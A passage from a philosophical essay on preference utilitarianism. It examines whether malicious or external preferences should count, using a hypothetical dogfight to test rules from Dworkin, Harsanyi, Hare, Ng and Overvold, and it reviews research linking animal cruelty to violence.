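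Dworkin denied that equality requires the payment. In his view, Charles is entitled to an equal vote and an equal opportunity to express his opinion. But Dworkin thought it "at least arguable" that officials should take Charles's disappointment into account when they balance the costs and benefits of the dam, perhaps weighting it for intensity. He suggested that a community facing a long series of such decisions might defer to Charles at least once.

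Suppose that Charles has a neighbour, Edgar, who hopes the fish will die slowly. Edgar will never go near the river and gains nothing from the dam. He only prefers a world in which the fish suffer. When an engineer proposes a channel that would let them escape, Edgar is as upset as Charles was about the dam. His preference is as impersonal and as strong as Charles's. If officials should weigh Charles's disappointment, they need a reason not to weigh Edgar's.

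Dworkin's reason for ignoring a racist's disappointment does not apply to Edgar. Dworkin thought that a good society would not compensate people for preferences that its fundamental institutions declare to be wrong. But he said that racial bigotry is disqualified because it conflicts with the proper conception of equality, and that the bigot need not be insincere or personally wicked. The equality he was discussing holds among people, and Edgar has nothing against any of them. Harsanyi's attitude reading would exclude Edgar's preference, because on that reading the fault lies in the malice.

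We should not rely too much on the Charles example. It comes from Dworkin's discussion of equality of welfare, the view that a fair distribution makes people equally well off in their success or enjoyment, which he goes on to reject. His remark about officials is a hedged aside, and he did not offer it as a revision of his test for utilitarian sums. Dworkin also did not consider the extension to Edgar, and he might have found a reason to treat the two men differently.

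The example does make Ruth's position look even stranger. Charles has no view about how much weight a fish's interests should have in the sum, so he does not contradict a utilitarian who counts only people, whereas Ruth does. Someone who applied both of the 1981 essays literally might therefore count Charles, who cares about the species, and Edgar, who wants the fish to suffer, but ignore Ruth, who thinks that each fish matters. Ruth's preference would be more likely to count if she gave up her theory and merely hoped, as Charles does, that things go well for fish.

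### Two rules that look like one

In The New York Review of Books, Dworkin stated his ban in two ways without distinguishing them. In one sentence he advised utilitarians not to count external preferences of any form, and in the next he described the reformed theory as one that counts only personal preferences. The first rule removes external preferences from Cᵢ, the list of a person's preferences that count, while the second adds only personal preferences to it. Both rules produce the same list if every preference is personal, external or a mixture of the two.

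That is a reasonable assumption when the preferences are about people. The white applicant's wishes concern either places for himself or places for others, and nothing is left over. Preferences about outsiders are left over if "others" means other people. On that reading, the rules give these results:

| Preference | Exclude external preferences | Count only personal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ann wants Ben's flat for herself | counts | does count |
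| Ann wants Ben to be miserable | does not count | does not count |
| Charles wants the snail darter to survive | counts | does not count |
| Edgar wants the fish to suffer | counts | does not count |
| The shopper wants cheap chicken | counts | does count |

If "others" includes fish, Edgar's preference is external and both rules exclude it. Charles's preference is still not external, because a species is not an individual who could receive a share of anything.

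Counting only personal preferences seems to be the safer rule for an outsider, since it excludes Edgar's wish without anyone having to decide whether a fish is an "other". But it excludes that wish partly because Edgar is willing to stay at home. The boy who chases the neighbour's cat wants to see it terrified, and what he sees is part of his own experience. His preference is therefore personal by the definition in Dworkin's essay on equality, so the rule would count it. Chang's suggestion that "goods" might mean sensory experiences would give the same result.

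Dworkin could reply that the boy's preference is parasitic, like the white student's preference for white classmates. The boy enjoys the sight only because he wants the cat to suffer. But the student's preference was tainted because it depended on contempt for people whose prospects should not depend on anyone's contempt. The same objection applies to the boy only if a cat's prospects should not depend on contempt either, and a utilitarian who does not count cats has not agreed to that.

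## What happens to the total when the victim is not counted?

Caleb wants to put on a fight in which the victim will be badly hurt. Selling the tickets is worth 2 to him, and he has no wish for anyone to suffer. Ben (not Ann's tenant) does want the victim to suffer, and the fight is worth 4 to him. Ana wants the victim spared. If the fight went ahead, she would lose 1 and the victim would lose 20. Nobody else minds either way.

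Neither Harsanyi nor Dworkin worked through a case like this, and the numbers are arbitrary, but the example helps distinguish the protection the tests give a victim from the protection of being in the base. In the first version, the victim is Dora, who is in the base with the other three. In the second, the victim is a stray dog outside the base, and both tests remove only wishes about members.

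| Test applied | Victim is Dora | Victim is the dog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 2 − 1 − 20 = −15 | 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 |
| Harsanyi's | 2 − 1 − 20 = −19 | 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 |
| Dworkin's | 2 − 20 = −18 | 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 |

The total for the dog rises to 6 if officials also dismiss Ana's wish as part of a rival theory about who counts.

If officials count Dora's loss, she is safe whichever test they use, and even if they use none. The two totals in the top row differ by 20, the size of her loss. Laundering protects her much less. Harsanyi's test lowers the total by 4 because it removes Ben's wish, and Dworkin's lowers it by only 3 because it also removes Ana's objection. If officials kept Harsanyi's test but left out Dora's loss, the total would be 2 − 1 = 1, and the fight would go ahead even though Ben's malice was not counted.

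While Dora is counted, her 20 outweighs Caleb's 2, and no filter is needed to stop him. If she is left out, his 2 would be enough to decide the matter, because neither test removes it. His preference is exploitative, since he would be just as happy selling the same number of tickets to a concert.

Laundering matters more when the victim's loss is small. If the event were a nasty prank and Dora's loss were only 4, the unfiltered total would be 4 + 2 − 1 − 4 = 1, and the prank would go ahead. Harsanyi's test would lower the total to −3 and Dworkin's to −2, so either would stop the prank. Laundering is therefore a second safeguard for Dora when her own loss is not quite enough to protect her.

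### Why Hare thought the sadist would lose

R. M. Hare thought utilitarians could manage without the second safeguard. In his essay in the Sen and Williams collection, he gave three reasons why a sadist would hardly ever get his way, even if his desires counted in full. The victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys. Other people can often offer the sadist a substitute pleasure, or even cure him. Letting sadists do what they want also has enormous side-effects.

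Hare accepted that, if these reasons failed, his theory implied that we should satisfy a Nazi's desire to have no Jews around if it were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved in removing them. He replied that no actual Nazi had a desire like that, and that our horror at the imaginary case is poor evidence against the theory.

He based this reply on a distinction between two levels of moral thinking. At the first level, people rely on fairly simple principles that they learned as children and can apply under stress. At the second, someone with plenty of time and all the facts works out the right answer to a specific case. Hare wanted us to use the second kind of thinking to choose which principles to teach, weighting each possible case by how likely it is. A sadist of heroic passion is very unlikely. Ordinary people have learned to find sadism repugnant because, in the cases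 they are likely to meet, it does more harm than good.

According to Chang, J. J. C. Smart similarly thought that we recoil from sadists because they invariably do harm in our universe, so our distaste for sadism is really a distaste for its consequences.

### Five persecutors for a person, one for a dog

Harsanyi was not satisfied with this defence. In *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988), which Chang quotes, he pointed out that if there are enough Nazis for each Jew, killing all the Jews will have the highest social utility, even if no individual Nazi's desire is fantastically strong. Chang makes the same argument and adds that, given the violent ethnic hatreds we actually see, the required ratio may not be fantastically high either, especially if there are very few victims.

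Four men like Ben could not outweigh Dora, since 16 + 2 − 1 − 20 = −3. With a fifth, the total is 1, and the fight goes ahead. If we ignore everyone except the victim and the persecutors, the rule is that persecution raises the total whenever

n > v / b

where n is the number of persecutors, b is what each of them gains, and v is what the victim loses. However large v is, some value of n exceeds v / b, provided that b is more than zero.

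According to Chang, Hare replied in the same 1988 volume that in all actual cases it is better to push our institutions towards abandoning harmful pleasures, and to hope that the people who indulge in them will soon change. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell similarly argue that thwarting such preferences may alter them and raise welfare in the long run. Chang objects that this makes the wrongness of genocide depend on whether bigots can change their tastes, which is no more plausible than making it depend on how many bigots there are. Even if we became convinced that their tastes were fixed, we would still oppose the genocide.

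Chang also doubts that only exotic cases cause trouble. Racist or xenophobic preferences might tip the balance on segregation or immigration restrictions, where the other considerations are closely matched. Even if our intuitions can mislead us in unusual cases, Hare has not shown that they do here. Someone might have all the facts and plenty of time to think, and still refuse to give a sadist's pleasure the same weight as an innocent one.

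Giving malice less weight does not solve the problem of numbers because, as Chang notes, some larger ratio would still justify the killing. If officials counted each Ben's wish at a tenth of its strength, it would take 48 Bens instead of five to outweigh Dora. If they excluded the wish altogether, no number of Bens could outweigh her, but enough people like Caleb still could. Eleven people who each made 2 from the fight would bring the total to 22 − 1 − 20 = 1 under Harsanyi's test, and to 2 under Dworkin's.

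When the victim is an outsider, the sum leaves out v, so the threshold for n is zero and a single persecutor is enough. Even a tenth of Ben's 4 would justify the fight if nobody else cared. Ana raises the threshold a little, but only because she happens to object.

Hare's first reason for expecting the sadist to lose therefore fails completely. The dog may suffer far more than Ben enjoys the fight, but the total doesn't include its suffering. Hare's second reason is only slightly stronger. If Ben would enjoy a violent film just as much as the fight, the film is no better by this total, and if it costs anything to make, it is worse. There is also no reason to cure him, because his taste for dogfights is a harmless pleasure by this measure. Officials might even have a reason to teach it to people who find it hard to enjoy anything else.

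Hare cannot dismiss the case as fantastic either. It requires only one cruel man and one dog, and the total favours the man even without extraordinary passions or numbers.

This is not an objection to Hare's own theory if its base includes dogs. He asks us to imagine ourselves in the situation of everyone an action affects, with their desires, and the fight affects the dog. The problem arises when someone applies his defence to a base that includes only people. Then only the fight's side-effects on people can count against it.

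### The side-effects of hurting a person and of hurting a dog

Hurting Dora would have many side effects on the rest of the town. Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, explains why many of these effects do not occur when the victim is an animal. Even a painless murder frightens everyone who hears about it, and the fear makes people less willing to trade or trust each other. A deer will not become anxious about a hunter's killing in the next valley because it never learns of it, although an animal that witnesses a killing may be terrified.

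Reciprocity also gives people little reason to treat most animals well. Another person may return a favour or take revenge, but most animals can't do either in a way that matters much to people. Tomasik makes an exception for animals that have long-term trusting relationships with people, which covers a pet dog but not a stray. It might therefore be bad on balance to betray a pet dog, even for a good reason.

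Tomasik thinks two of the usual utilitarian reasons for firm rules still clearly apply to animals. A rule against harming individuals guards against gross errors in weighing harms and benefits, and it stops people from passing off selfish behaviour as a sacrifice for the greater good. But Tomasik counts animal suffering. If the total leaves it out, underestimating how much the dog will suffer doesn't change the result, and Caleb has no need to pretend that his profit serves the greater good.

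Hare's simple principles might protect the dog. He thought parents should teach principles that children cannot break without the greatest repugnance, and that are general enough to learn and to apply in a hurry. "Don't be cruel" is easier to teach than "don't be cruel to members of the base", so a sensible parent might teach the first even if only the second raised the total. But Hare also expected people's principles to become more complex with experience, and people seem to have little trouble learning exceptions for animals. Frank Ascione's definition of animal abuse, the one researchers use most often, covers only socially unacceptable behaviour, so it excludes hunting and ordinary farming.

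### Does cruelty to animals make people violent?

The best-known indirect argument is Immanuel Kant's. He held that we have no duties directly to animals, but that someone who is cruel to them becomes hardened in his dealings with people. If he was right, cruelty to the dog would later harm people, and the total would include that harm.

Any effect on violence against people would have to be quite large to rule out the fight. The total is 5, so if an attack on a person counts as −20 for the victim, the fight would have to raise the expected number of attacks by more than 0.25. A bigger audience might lead to more attacks, but every extra spectator like Ben also adds 4 to the total, so each would have to add more than a one-in-five chance of another attack to lower it.

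Criminologists have studied a version of Kant's claim, called the graduation or progression hypothesis, that people start with animals and move on to human victims. The main alternative, the deviance generalisation hypothesis, holds that cruelty to animals is one of many kinds of antisocial behaviour that tend to occur together, often because they share causes such as a violent home. The two hypotheses predict many of the same correlations but imply different totals. If a violent home made Ben cruel to both dogs and people, cancelling the dogfight would not make him less dangerous to the people he lives with.

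Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera (2019), in *The relationship between animal cruelty in children and adolescent and interpersonal violence*, reviewed 32 studies published between 1995 and 2017. They found that repeated cruelty to animals in childhood and adolescence predicted violence against people in adulthood, and concluded that the evidence gave some support to both hypotheses. But 27 of the studies either measured people at a single time or asked them to recall their past. Eighteen used prison inmates, and ten of the papers drew on the same two groups, of 180 and 261 men. Studies of inmates can't show how many cruel children grow up to be peaceful, because those children are not in the sample.

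The same review describes two meta-analyses that Glenn Walters published in 2013. In the first, which combined 14 studies, violent offenders were more likely than non-violent ones to have been cruel to animals. In the second, which was smaller, cruelty was as closely related to non-violent offending as to violent offending. The second result is a problem for the graduation hypothesis, which gives no reason to expect children who are cruel to animals to go on to commit non-violent crimes such as shoplifting.

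Surveys of ordinary young people avoid the problem with prisons. *Juveniles and Animal Abuse in Finland* (2024) used a representative sample of 5,674 pupils, mostly aged 15 or 16, of whom about 5 per cent had hurt an animal on purpose. These pupils were more likely to have bullied others and to have committed offences such as theft and vandalism. But violent offending had no association with hurting animals once the analysis controlled for these and other differences. The link with bullying suggests that some young people pick on whoever is weaker, which is fairly close to what Kant feared. The survey asked about all of these behaviours at the same time, however, so it cannot show whether the cruelty to animals came first.

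A much larger French survey also fits the idea of shared causes. Bègue, Garcet and Weinberger (2025), in *Intentional Harm to Animals*, questioned 55,040 students in higher education, and 6.4 per cent reported having abused an animal. Abuse was more common among students who were callous or had difficulty controlling their impulses, and among those who had seen their father attack their mother. Callousness might result from hurting animals, as Kant's argument requires, but it might just as well be why these students hurt them.

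Police records tend to show a closer connection with violence. In November 2025 Wildlife and Countryside Link, a British coalition that campaigns on wildlife, reported a police unit's analysis of 128 wildlife criminals, which connected 59 per cent of them with violent offences and 58 per cent with theft or criminal damage. But people already known to the police are an unrepresentative group, and we would expect similar figures for violence and property crime if wildlife crime is part of a general habit of breaking the law.

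*Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* (2020) notes that research on larger datasets has not supported the graduation hypothesis, but it reports that dogfighting in particular has links to drugs, weapons and gangs. These crimes harm people in the base, so they could be a reason to break up a dogfighting ring, but they are a weaker reason to refuse Caleb a licence. Some of the connection may exist because dogfighting is illegal and so attracts people already willing to break the law. A licensed fight might attract a different crowd.

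Together, these studies make it reasonable to be warier of someone who tortures animals for fun, but they don't show that allowing him to do it makes him much more dangerous to people. That would have to be true for the total to count against allowing it when the animal is left out.

### Harm that nobody enjoys

Even if Kant was right about Ben, he may have been wrong about Caleb, who takes no pleasure in the harm. LSE's *Understanding the differences between intentional animal cruelty and neglect* (2022) describes research on animal abuse in which deliberate cruelty often occurred alongside violent crime. Neglect made up two-thirds of the incidents and usually occurred without any other crime. A farmer who lets his cattle starve because feed is expensive resembles Caleb more than Ben, though neglect is not the same as exploitation.

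Slaughterhouses provide a better test, because the people who work in them kill animals legally, in large numbers and for wages. *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment* (Slade and Alleyne, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found high rates of depression and anxiety among slaughterhouse workers, which count toward the total because the workers are in the base. Only two of the studies covered crime, and both compared rural counties in the United States. One associated slaughterhouses with 22 per cent more arrests overall and 166 per cent more arrests for rape, but neither consistently supported a link with other violent crime. The review classes rape as a sexual offence, not a violent one, so its finding of "no support" for a link with violence is less reassuring than it sounds. The county figures also could not show whether slaughterhouse workers had committed the crimes.

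The best evidence for an indirect effect comes from Colombia, where a 2007 sanitary reform led more than 400 slaughterhouses to close at different times in different places. *Slaughterhouse Closures and Reduced Crime Rates* (2025) compared changes in crime between 2005 and 2024 in municipalities with and without closures. Assault and theft fell, and stayed lower, where every slaughterhouse had closed. Because the reform was about hygiene rather than crime, the comparison comes much closer to showing cause and effect than the surveys do.

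It is less clear why crime fell. Killing animals may have made workers more aggressive, as Kant would have predicted. The study's results also fit an economic explanation, in which closures changed who lived and worked in the area. A fall in theft as well as assault does not show which explanation is right, since hardened people might steal more too. If the slaughter moved to another town, some of the crime may have moved with it, and the national total would fall by less than the local figures suggest.

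But if the whole effect comes from hardening, it would give officials a reason to automate the killing or move it far from where people live, as well as a reason to stop it. Caleb could similarly replace the handlers with machines and keep Ben out. Each change would reduce the harm to people but not the harm to the dog.

Some kinds of cruelty might even benefit people in the base. Bègue and colleagues note that frustrated people sometimes take out their aggression on an animal because it is weaker than a person and less likely to retaliate. None of these studies shows that this makes people safer. But if Ben would otherwise have beaten up Dora, a total that counts her but not the dog would add another 20 in favour of the fight because she was spared the attack.

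## Can the tests be rewritten so that the victim's identity does not matter?

If the total leaves out a dog's pain, the side-effects of hurting the dog are unlikely to protect it. A test that worked the same way whether or not the victim was counted might do better. A motive test would exclude malicious preferences whatever their target. An own-life test would count only what people want for their own lives, so it would exclude their wishes about anyone else's life, kind or cruel.

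On the attitude reading, Harsanyi's ban is roughly the motive test. The own-life test is close to the view he held later. Applying either test to a dog outside the base is an inference.

### Excluding malice whatever its target

Under the motive test, a preference has no weight if the person wants a being to suffer for the sake of the suffering. Ben's wish to see the dog hurt therefore doesn't count. To exclude it, officials need only believe that the dog can suffer, and they don't have to decide whether the dog is a member of any community.

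The test is undemanding, since all of Ben's non-malicious preferences still count in full, including any about dogs. It also fits how most people think about cruelty. Hardly anyone would need to know whether the town had counted an animal before deciding that Ben's enjoyment of its agony was no reason to stage the fight.

Thomas Hurka (2001), in *Virtue, vice and value*, explains this reaction with a theory that starts from basic goods and evils, such as pleasure and pain, and adds rules about people's attitudes to them. It is good to love something good for its own sake or to hate something evil, and evil to love something evil or hate something good. The rules also apply to attitudes about other attitudes, so if it is bad to enjoy a dog's pain, it is also bad to admire someone for enjoying it. Several early twentieth-century philosophers, including G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross, held views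 of this kind.

On this account, Ben's pleasure in the dog's pain is bad in itself, even if it never makes him dangerous to people. It doesn't matter that the dog is outside the base, because it still feels pain.

Hurka's account doesn't quite support giving Ben's preference a weight of zero, though. On that account, his pleasure is good as a pleasure and bad as a love of evil. If the badness were greater than the goodness, his enjoyment should count against the fight instead of being left out. And his pleasure is bad only because the dog's pain is bad. An official who relied on Hurka to exclude Ben's 4 would have to agree that the dog's pain is an evil, and then explain why the total includes nothing for that pain, which most of us would think much worse than the pleasure somebody takes in it.

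Not everyone agrees that malicious pleasures are bad. Law (2007) defended the title claim of *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, and Fletcher (2008) argued that our intuitions about such pleasures may mislead us in *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism and the Value of (at Least Some) Malicious Pleasures*. In *No, It Isn't*, Playford (2018) replied to Law that pleasure as such is not an intrinsic good, although it plays a crucial part in a good life.

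The motive test does not depend on whether Law or Playford is right. If Law is right, the fight benefits Ben, but officials could still hold that this kind of benefit gives nobody else a reason to provide it. If Playford is right, Ben's pleasure may have no value of its own, but a preference utilitarian would still count his wish for the fight unless something excluded it.

### Smart's deluded sadist

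J. J. C. Smart's most direct challenge to views like Hurka's appears in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). He imagined a universe with only one sentient being, who wrongly believes that there are others in terrible torment and is delighted by the thought. Smart compared this universe with an empty one, and with one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it. He preferred the sadist's universe to both, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody for him to harm.

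Smart admitted that it is hard not to find the sadist repugnant, but he put this down to the harm that sadists regularly do. If, as children, we had received an electric shock every time we tasted cheese, we would find cheese repugnant too.

Smart didn't much mind if anyone disagreed, because he thought that in all actual cases there are enough other reasons to abhor sadism. That is a fair answer if the total includes the victims. But if the total leaves out dogs, the chief reason for abhorring Ben's sadism is missing, and a real dog in the pit affects the total no more than the sadist's imaginary victims do. Smart left open whether utilitarian benevolence extends to all mankind or to all sentient beings.

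The case is also less troublesome for preference utilitarians than for Smart, who was discussing pleasure. The sadist wants other beings to suffer, and none do, so he isn't getting what he wants. Harsanyi stressed that people want real success, love and respect, not just the illusion of them. He thought a person's informed preferences would presumably give less weight to pleasures that rest on false beliefs. So his theory might discount much of the sadist's delight even without a ban on malice.

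To remove this complication, suppose the sadist knows his victims are imaginary but still enjoys the thought of their agony. He is then much like someone playing a cruel video game.

### Must there be a victim?

Leo spends his evenings tormenting a character in a video game. He knows the character feels nothing, but he likes to hear it scream. Whether the motive test excludes his preference depends on whether malice requires a real victim, a victim the person believes is real, or no victim at all.

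| Preference | Real victim required | Believed victim required | No victim required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben enjoys the dog's pain | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Smart's sadist enjoys pain that he wrongly thinks is real | counts | excluded | excluded |
| Leo enjoys the screams of a character he knows feels nothing | counts | counts | excluded |

The version that requires no victim has some philosophical support. Moore thought cruelty equally odious whether the pain is real or imaginary, and Hurka applied his own account to the morality of fantasy. As a rule for adding up preferences, though, it excludes too much. It might exclude an audience's wish to see a villain come to a gruesome end. And if a town ignored Leo's taste in games, he would be worse off and no one would be spared any pain. A revised test meant to protect outsiders does not need to address whatever may be wrong with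 Leo.

A test that requires a real victim protects the beings that need protection. But Smart's sadist has the same motive as Ben, so a test that treats them differently is no longer only about motive. Requiring only that the person believes there is a victim is closer to the original idea. The two versions also differ little in practice as long as officials count idealised preferences, because a fully informed person believes there is a victim only if there is one.

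The two versions can give different answers when nobody knows whether there is a real victim. Suppose Nora likes to insult a chatbot until it begs her to stop, and neither she nor the officials know whether it can suffer. The officials could ask whether she would lose interest if she learned that it felt nothing. If she would, then she is hoping for real suffering, and they can already exclude her preference under a test based on her beliefs and hopes. Under a test that requires a real victim, they can't exclude it until they know whether the chatbot can suffer.

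If she would not lose interest, she is more like Leo. But the officials should also ask whether she would stop if she learned that the chatbot did suffer. If she would carry on because she enjoys the performance and the chatbot's suffering doesn't bother her, her preference is exploitative, not hostile, and it still counts under the motive test even if the chatbot is in agony. The same goes for a spectator at the dogfight who would be equally happy watching two convincing mechanical dogs. The protection the test gives a digital mind therefore depends on how many of the people who mistreat it want it to suffer, and there may not be many.

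### Respecting preferences or judging character

Harsanyi and Goodin both hoped to exclude some preferences without judging how other people should live. Goodin, whom Chang quotes, looked for reasons "located in the logic of the social decision process". Anyone who proposes to add up people's preferences on equal terms has a reason of this kind to ignore a wish that some of those people should count for less, but neither Ann nor Ben has such a wish.

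The objection to Ben's preference must therefore have another basis, and Harsanyi had ruled out an obvious one. In his paper on substantive goods, he imagined a gifted young man called Peter, who could become either a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history. An observer might rightly say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his chances of a job. But Harsanyi thought it quite inappropriate to say that Peter has chosen wrongly because mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, if Peter has no desire to be guided by that standard. Calling Ben's taste for dogfights bad, when it satisfies him and harms no person, looks like the same kind of criticism.

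The natural reply is that Peter's career in history doesn't hurt anybody, whereas the fight hurts the dog. This seems right, but it relies on the dog's suffering as a moral reason, and no longer on Ben's character. It is hard to see why that reason should cancel Ben's 4 but have no bearing on Caleb's 2.

A supporter of the motive test could instead accept that it is a judgement of character. Chang reports that the economist Peter Hammond suggested counting only self-interested preferences and "good" ones, using ethical criteria to decide which are good. Chang also points out that a theory can take the source of people's satisfaction into account and still evaluate policies entirely by their results. Such a theory is coherent and may well be better than one that counts sadism. But its values no longer all come from what people want, so anyone who adopted preference utilitarianism to avoid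 judging people's tastes loses that advantage.

### Counting only what people want for their own lives

The own-life test does not require anyone to judge Ben's motives. By 1988 Harsanyi had come to agree with Dworkin that "the very nature of utilitarian ethics suggests the exclusion of all external preferences". This view excludes both a father's wish for his daughter's happiness and a sadist's wish for his neighbour's misery, so it no longer matters which reading of the earlier ban was right.

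A note to Harsanyi's paper on substantive goods is slight evidence that the new ban would also cover wishes about animals. In it, he wanted to keep what he called extraneous desires, such as those about the distant future or remote parts of the universe, out of the social total "together with all other external preferences". The word "other" suggests that he regarded a wish about a distant galaxy as an external preference. If external preferences need not be about people, Ben's wish about the dog is presumably one too.

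Allan Gibbard's cake example, which Sobel (1998) discusses in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, shows why anyone would want to exclude kind preferences. Iago wants the whole cake. Desdemona would happily eat it all if it would otherwise go to waste, but she thinks an even split would be fair. If we split the difference between their first choices, Iago gets three-quarters, and Desdemona loses out because she was fair-minded. If each reports only what they want for themselves, both ask for the whole cake and each gets half. Desdemona's concern for Iago was unnecessary because the procedure already took his appetite into account.

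If Iago is replaced by a hungry dog that is not in the base, Desdemona would still like to share the cake equally, but the test counts only her own appetite. Nobody else has a claim, so she gets the whole cake. Excluding her kindness was fair to her when Iago could ask for cake himself, but here it leaves out the only preference that would have fed the dog.

### Where someone's own life stops

In an essay in Miller and Williams's collection *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (1982), Mark Overvold tried to specify which desires concern a person's own life. He was defining self-interest, not proposing a filter for public policy. If people's welfare consisted in getting whatever they most wanted, all things considered, then a woman who knowingly died to save a stranger would be promoting her own welfare, and deliberate self-sacrifice would be impossible.

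Overvold therefore counted only desires for states of affairs in which the person is an essential constituent:

An outcome at time t can be part of S's self-interest only if it could not obtain at t unless S existed at t.

Ben's thrills pass this test because he can't feel them at a time when he doesn't exist, but the dog's suffering fails it because the dog can suffer whether or not Ben exists. However, the outcome can be reworded to pass, since "Ben lives in a world where the dog suffers" does require Ben to exist. Overvold added that the person must want the outcome because of his own part in it. If a husband wants to make his wife happy only because he wants her to be happy, whoever brings it about, his desire is not self-interested. It is self-interested if he cares only about being the one who makes her happy. For mixed cases, Overvold asked what the person would choose if he had no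 desires about outcomes that could occur without him.

This excludes Ben's bare wish that the dog suffer. But Overvold accepted that people often feel satisfied when they get what they want for others, and that this satisfaction promotes their welfare because it is one of their own experiences. He was discussing people who want to help, but his point applies equally to people who want to harm. Ben's thrill at the ringside is his own experience, just as a fan's enjoyment of a football match is.

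Thomas Carson, whom Sobel quotes, observed that Overvold's proposal requires us to subtract the purely other-regarding part of a mixed desire. If half of Ben's 4 came from wanting the dog to suffer whether or not he saw it, only the other 2 would count, making the total 4. Overvold's proposal thus gives less weight to the man who cares most about the dog's suffering than to the man who cares most about having a good view of it.

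Overvold's test also admits preferences of conscience that we would not normally call self-interested. Sobel points out that a resolution to keep one's promises, or never to kill, passes because it is about one's own conduct. Ana's resolution never to help stage a dogfight would therefore count, but her wish that nobody else stage one would not. Sobel's broader objection is that people care about many things besides their own welfare. Someone might sincerely prefer saving 10,000 acres of rain forest to an important boost to her career. A theory that counts only her welfare gives the forest no direct weight on her behalf, however much it matters to her.

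### Ng on concern and enjoyment

Ng made a different distinction in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999). He argued that the total should consist of people's happiness, not their preferences, and he distinguished two ways of caring about someone else's welfare. Another person's welfare can change how happy you are, which he called the minding effect. It can also change what you prefer, beyond any change in your own happiness, which he called the concerning effect.

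To show that pure concern exists, Ng imagined a devil who gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. If you press A, you will live in bliss and everyone else will go to hell. If you press B, you will have slightly less bliss and everyone else will be very happy. If you do nothing, everyone goes to hell, including you. Whatever you do, you will forget this world, so you cannot feel guilty later. Ng expected most people to press B, and they can't be doing so for the sake of their own happiness.

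He wanted the social total to include minding but leave out pure concern, and explained why with a small table of numbers. In it, the first person cares only about his own welfare. The second cares half as much about his welfare as about her own, so her preference score is her welfare plus half of his.

| Situation | His welfare | Her welfare | Her preference score | Total welfare | Total preference score |
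|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| z | 8 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 |

If only x and y are possible, total welfare is higher for x but the total preference score is higher for y. Ng thought x was clearly better. The man's welfare counts one and a half times in the preference scores, once for him and another half through the woman's concern for him, while hers counts only once.

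Ng added that pure concern should not count if the total already takes full account of the other individuals' welfare. He also allowed that "others" might include animals. But his condition fails for a dog outside the base. Suppose the first individual is the dog, and the choice is between x and z. The woman prefers z, by 9 to 8, because the dog is much better off in z. An official who counts only her welfare will choose x, by 7 to 5. Counting her concern would have given the dog's welfare half the usual weight. Excluding it reduces that weight to zero, and does not correct any double counting.

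Ng's reason for including minding is persuasive when the feeling is grief. He pointed out that a mother may suffer more from her child's death than from starvation, and it would be absurd to ignore her suffering because it is about somebody else. But Ben's delight is also about somebody else, and if it makes him happier by 4, it counts toward the total under Ng's distinction. Ng said that practical difficulties and bad side-effects might force officials to disregard many such feelings, but he set those problems aside, and they are not obviously reasons to exclude Ben's in particular.

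Whether Ana's objection counts depends on her temperament. If she opposes the fight calmly, on principle, her objection is pure concern and does not count. If the fight makes her miserable, her misery counts. Her misery would therefore help the dog more than the correctness of her objection would.

### Preferences that rest on moral views

Chang wanted to exclude external preferences, but thought Dworkin had excluded too much by also rejecting personal preferences that depend on moral views. Chang's example is an ascetic who lives frugally so that other people can have more. Dworkin would have treated this preference as parasitic on an external one. Chang objected that a planner who ignored it would have a reason to push the ascetic to consume more, as if his morals were distorting his behaviour, and likewise to get environmentalists to recycle less. Both results would conflict with the liberal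 idea that people should decide for themselves what to value in their own lives.

On Chang's view, a preference about one's own life counts even if it has a moral basis. Someone who wants to avoid seeing pornography for moral reasons has a legitimate interest in limits on its public display, but their wish to stop others from reading it in private does not count.

The same principle would give Ana some influence over the dogfight. If she doesn't want to walk past the pit or hear the dogs, her preference is about her own life, so it counts even though it comes from her belief that dogs matter. But Caleb can satisfy it by moving the fight to a soundproof barn, which makes no difference to the dog.

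The principle's implications for Ben are less clear. If a personal preference can count despite its moral basis, perhaps his wish to watch can count despite its malicious basis. Chang would not accept this if the victim were Dora, because his reason for counting morally based personal preferences was that they are compatible with equal concern for others. But he meant equal concern for persons, which is compatible with Ben's wish to watch a dogfight.

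### The dogfight again

In these totals, Ana's objection is calm and principled:

| Test applied | Ben | Caleb | Ana | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Motive test | excluded | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Own-life test, without Ben's enjoyment | excluded | 2 | excluded | 2 |
| Own-life test, with Ben's enjoyment | 4 | 2 | excluded | 6 |

If the fight distressed Ana, the last total would be 5, the same as with no test. The fight goes ahead in every row because the table leaves out the dog's loss of 20.

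The motive test is better for the dog than the own-life test, mainly because it counts Ana's objection. With two more people like her, the total would be 2 − 3 = −1, and the town would refuse the licence. Under the own-life test, no number of calm objectors could change the result. That test might even be worse for the dog than no test, since it can exclude Ana's objection while still counting Ben's enjoyment.

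Caleb's 2 appears in every row because his preference is not malicious and concerns his own income. The shopper's wish for cheap chicken passes both tests for the same reasons.

The motive test could be extended from malice to callousness, since a person can have a bad attitude to suffering without wanting it, but officials would then need to know how much the suffering matters. They can recognise Ben's malice without knowing how bad the dog's pain is. Caleb knows what will happen to the dog and goes ahead for a modest profit, but accepting some harm isn't enough to make him callous. Almost everything people do does some harm to someone, and we don't call a man callous for driving to work although he may hit a hedgehog. To say that Caleb cares too little about the dog's pain, officials would have to know how much it should weigh against his profit, and they could then put that figure straight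 into the total.

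## Can the concern of the people who are counted protect those who are not?

After the motive test, the dogfight had a total of 1, and two more people like Ana would have stopped it. Perhaps people's concern could protect the dog even if it stays outside the base. Officials would ignore Ben's wish to see the dog hurt and count Ana's wish to spare it.

The own-life test excludes both Ana's calm objection and Ben's malice. The motive test excludes the malice and keeps the objection, but it also keeps kind wishes about people, which Ng and the later Harsanyi wanted to exclude. A combined rule would exclude a preference if it is malicious or if it concerns the welfare of someone whose welfare is already in the total.

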